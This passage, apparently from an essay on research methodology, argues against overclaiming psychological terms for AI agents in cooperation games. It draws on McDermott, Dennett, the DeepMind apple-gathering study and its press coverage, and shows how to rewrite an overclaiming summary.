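These researchers accept that many people give more when others do, but they disagree about why. More than twenty years of experiments haven't settled the question, even though people can answer questions about what they understood. It would be strange to claim greater certainty about a trained agent's motives from a few hundred games.

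Experimenters can use a non-social partner with language models too. For example, the prompt could say that a random-number generator chooses the other moves and that nobody receives its points. If the model still matches the generator's cooperative moves, its matching does not depend on anyone benefiting. If it stops, we can't conclude that it cares about people, because it may have learned from text that people treat random devices and partners differently.

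### Names that assume the result

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. A programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may persuade readers, and himself, that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

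One way to test a label such as "forgiving" is to replace "forgiving agent" with "agent 34" in the paper and see whether the remaining evidence would lead a reader to call the agent forgiving.

Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina made a related argument in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (2019). Readers interpret terms such as "theory of mind" in light of earlier research on humans and other animals. Someone who learns that an agent "trusts" its partner may expect it to take risks for that partner in other situations, or to react differently to a betrayal than to an accident. If the only evidence is a cooperative opening move, "trusts" implies much more than was tested.

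*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily and relied too much on anecdotes. In one famous anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have been naming the swan, or signing about the water and then the bird.

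A hand-picked log from a repeated game can also make an agent look treacherous when it isn't. An agent that defects at random in 2% of rounds will sometimes cooperate for forty rounds and then defect in the last one. The remedy is to report how often this pattern occurs, and how often it occurs in a control.

### DeepMind's "aggressive" apple gatherers

In February 2017, Wired's UK edition reported that a DeepMind AI had learned to become "highly aggressive" when it felt it was going to lose. ScienceAlert, a science news site, wrote of aggression in "stressful situations". Both were covering *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, by Joel Leibo, Vinicius Zambaldi and colleagues.

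In the paper's Gathering game, two agents collect apples on a small map for one point each. They can also fire a beam, which earns no points in itself but removes the other player from the game for a while after two hits. The researchers trained agents in many versions of the game, varying how quickly the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after being hit. They measured how often the agents fired and called this rate "aggressiveness". Agents trained where apples were scarce generally fired more.

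The word came from the paper, which defined it, but the press added a feeling and a trigger that the researchers hadn't measured. The agents earned points for apples but none for finishing ahead of the other player. Removing a competitor leaves more apples for whoever remains, which is enough to explain why firing would earn an agent more points when apples are scarce.

The reports also described a difference between training conditions as a reaction during play. The researchers compared agents trained with different supplies of apples. This doesn't show that an agent trained with plenty of apples would start firing if apples ran short. To test that, an experimenter would freeze a trained agent's weights and reduce the supply during the game.

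Even "aggressive" can imply more than a firing rate supports. An agent that fires only when fired upon could have the same rate as one that always fires first. Pairing each agent with a scripted partner that never fires would distinguish them. The paper also found that agents with larger networks fired more, and it attributed this to skill, since hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking up apples.

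### When a psychological term is useful

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the use of such terms in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without examining its code. Dennett thought that this predictive success justifies talk of beliefs and desires, and that it is a mistake to demand some further inner ingredient.

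On this view, enough evidence about behaviour could support a claim about mental states, but only if the mental term predicts something that a plainer description doesn't. Within a single game, "resents its partner" predicts nothing beyond "defects until the end of the game". A case for resentment would need much more varied behaviour. For example, the agent might give up points to harm that partner in a different game, and behave differently if it learned that the partner's defection had been an accident.

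Psychological words can also be useful as names for exact definitions. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, describe a common type of human player as a "moody" conditional cooperator. After defecting, the player cooperates with a fixed probability q. After cooperating, the player cooperates again with probability

(1 − x)p₀ + xp₁

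where x is the share of the other players who cooperated in the last round, and p₁ is larger than p₀. If p₀ is 0.4, p₁ is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a player whose groupmates split evenly will cooperate 60% of the time after cooperating and 20% of the time after defecting. Anyone can check whether an agent is "moody" in this sense without knowing whether it has moods.

Defining a term also makes it possible to show that a claim using it is false. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could dispute the "punishment" attributed to pricing agents because they first defined it as a response that makes departing from a set price unprofitable. If "punishment" had meant only that prices fell after a price cut, they would have had little to dispute.

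Readers still hear a word's ordinary meaning when a paper defines it, as the coverage of the Gathering game shows. A researcher can reduce the risk by choosing a word with fewer connotations. "Retaliates" is safer than "resents", and "beam-use rate" is safer than "aggressiveness".

### Trying the label on a new partner

A practical way to judge a label is to use it to predict how the agent will play with a new partner, and to write the prediction down before the game. Houser and Kurzban similarly checked the types they had assigned against later games with reshuffled groups.

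Suppose a researcher says that an agent holds a grudge because it kept defecting after its partner's only defection, in round 3. An agent playing win-stay lose-shift would have made the same moves. If the next partner defects in rounds 3 and 4, an agent with a grudge would defect from round 4 onwards, while one playing win-stay lose-shift would return to cooperation in round 5. If the agent does cooperate then, "grudge" was the wrong word for its disposition.

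A label should also predict the agent's behavior better than a simple forecast, such as its average cooperation rate with earlier partners. If it doesn't, the researcher may as well report the average. Since a language model's cooperation can change with the wording of the prompt, a label tested with one wording applies only to that wording until researchers test others.

Labels that name a type of agent are especially risky because they suggest the agent always behaves that way. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* found that even members who usually received more help than they gave still helped others at times, and many members changed roles from one order to the next. The study therefore treats reciprocity as a matter of probabilities rather than fixed types. Rates convey this better than nouns like "reciprocator" or "free-rider".

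### Rewriting an overclaiming sentence

Consider this invented summary of a test:

> The agents trust their partners and resent betrayal, but they are quick to forgive.

Suppose the evidence for "trust" is that the agents usually cooperated in the first round. "Resent betrayal" refers to their defecting after a scripted partner did, and "quick to forgive" to their cooperating again after it had returned to cooperation. "Their partners" is too broad, because the evidence for the last two claims comes from one script. With invented figures, the sentence could become:

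> Twenty frozen agents from separate training runs played ten-round prisoner's dilemma games and cooperated in the first round of 98% of games. When an otherwise cooperative scripted partner defected in round 5, the agents defected in round 6 in 72% of games, compared with 3% of control games without that defection. In round 7, they cooperated in 85% of the games with the defection and 97% of the controls.

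This wording is less memorable, but another researcher could repeat the test and find it wrong. It also tells readers that the partner defected only once, so they can see that the agents may have resumed cooperation for that reason or may have done so even after more defections. The word "forgive" is a guess until someone tests a longer run of defections.
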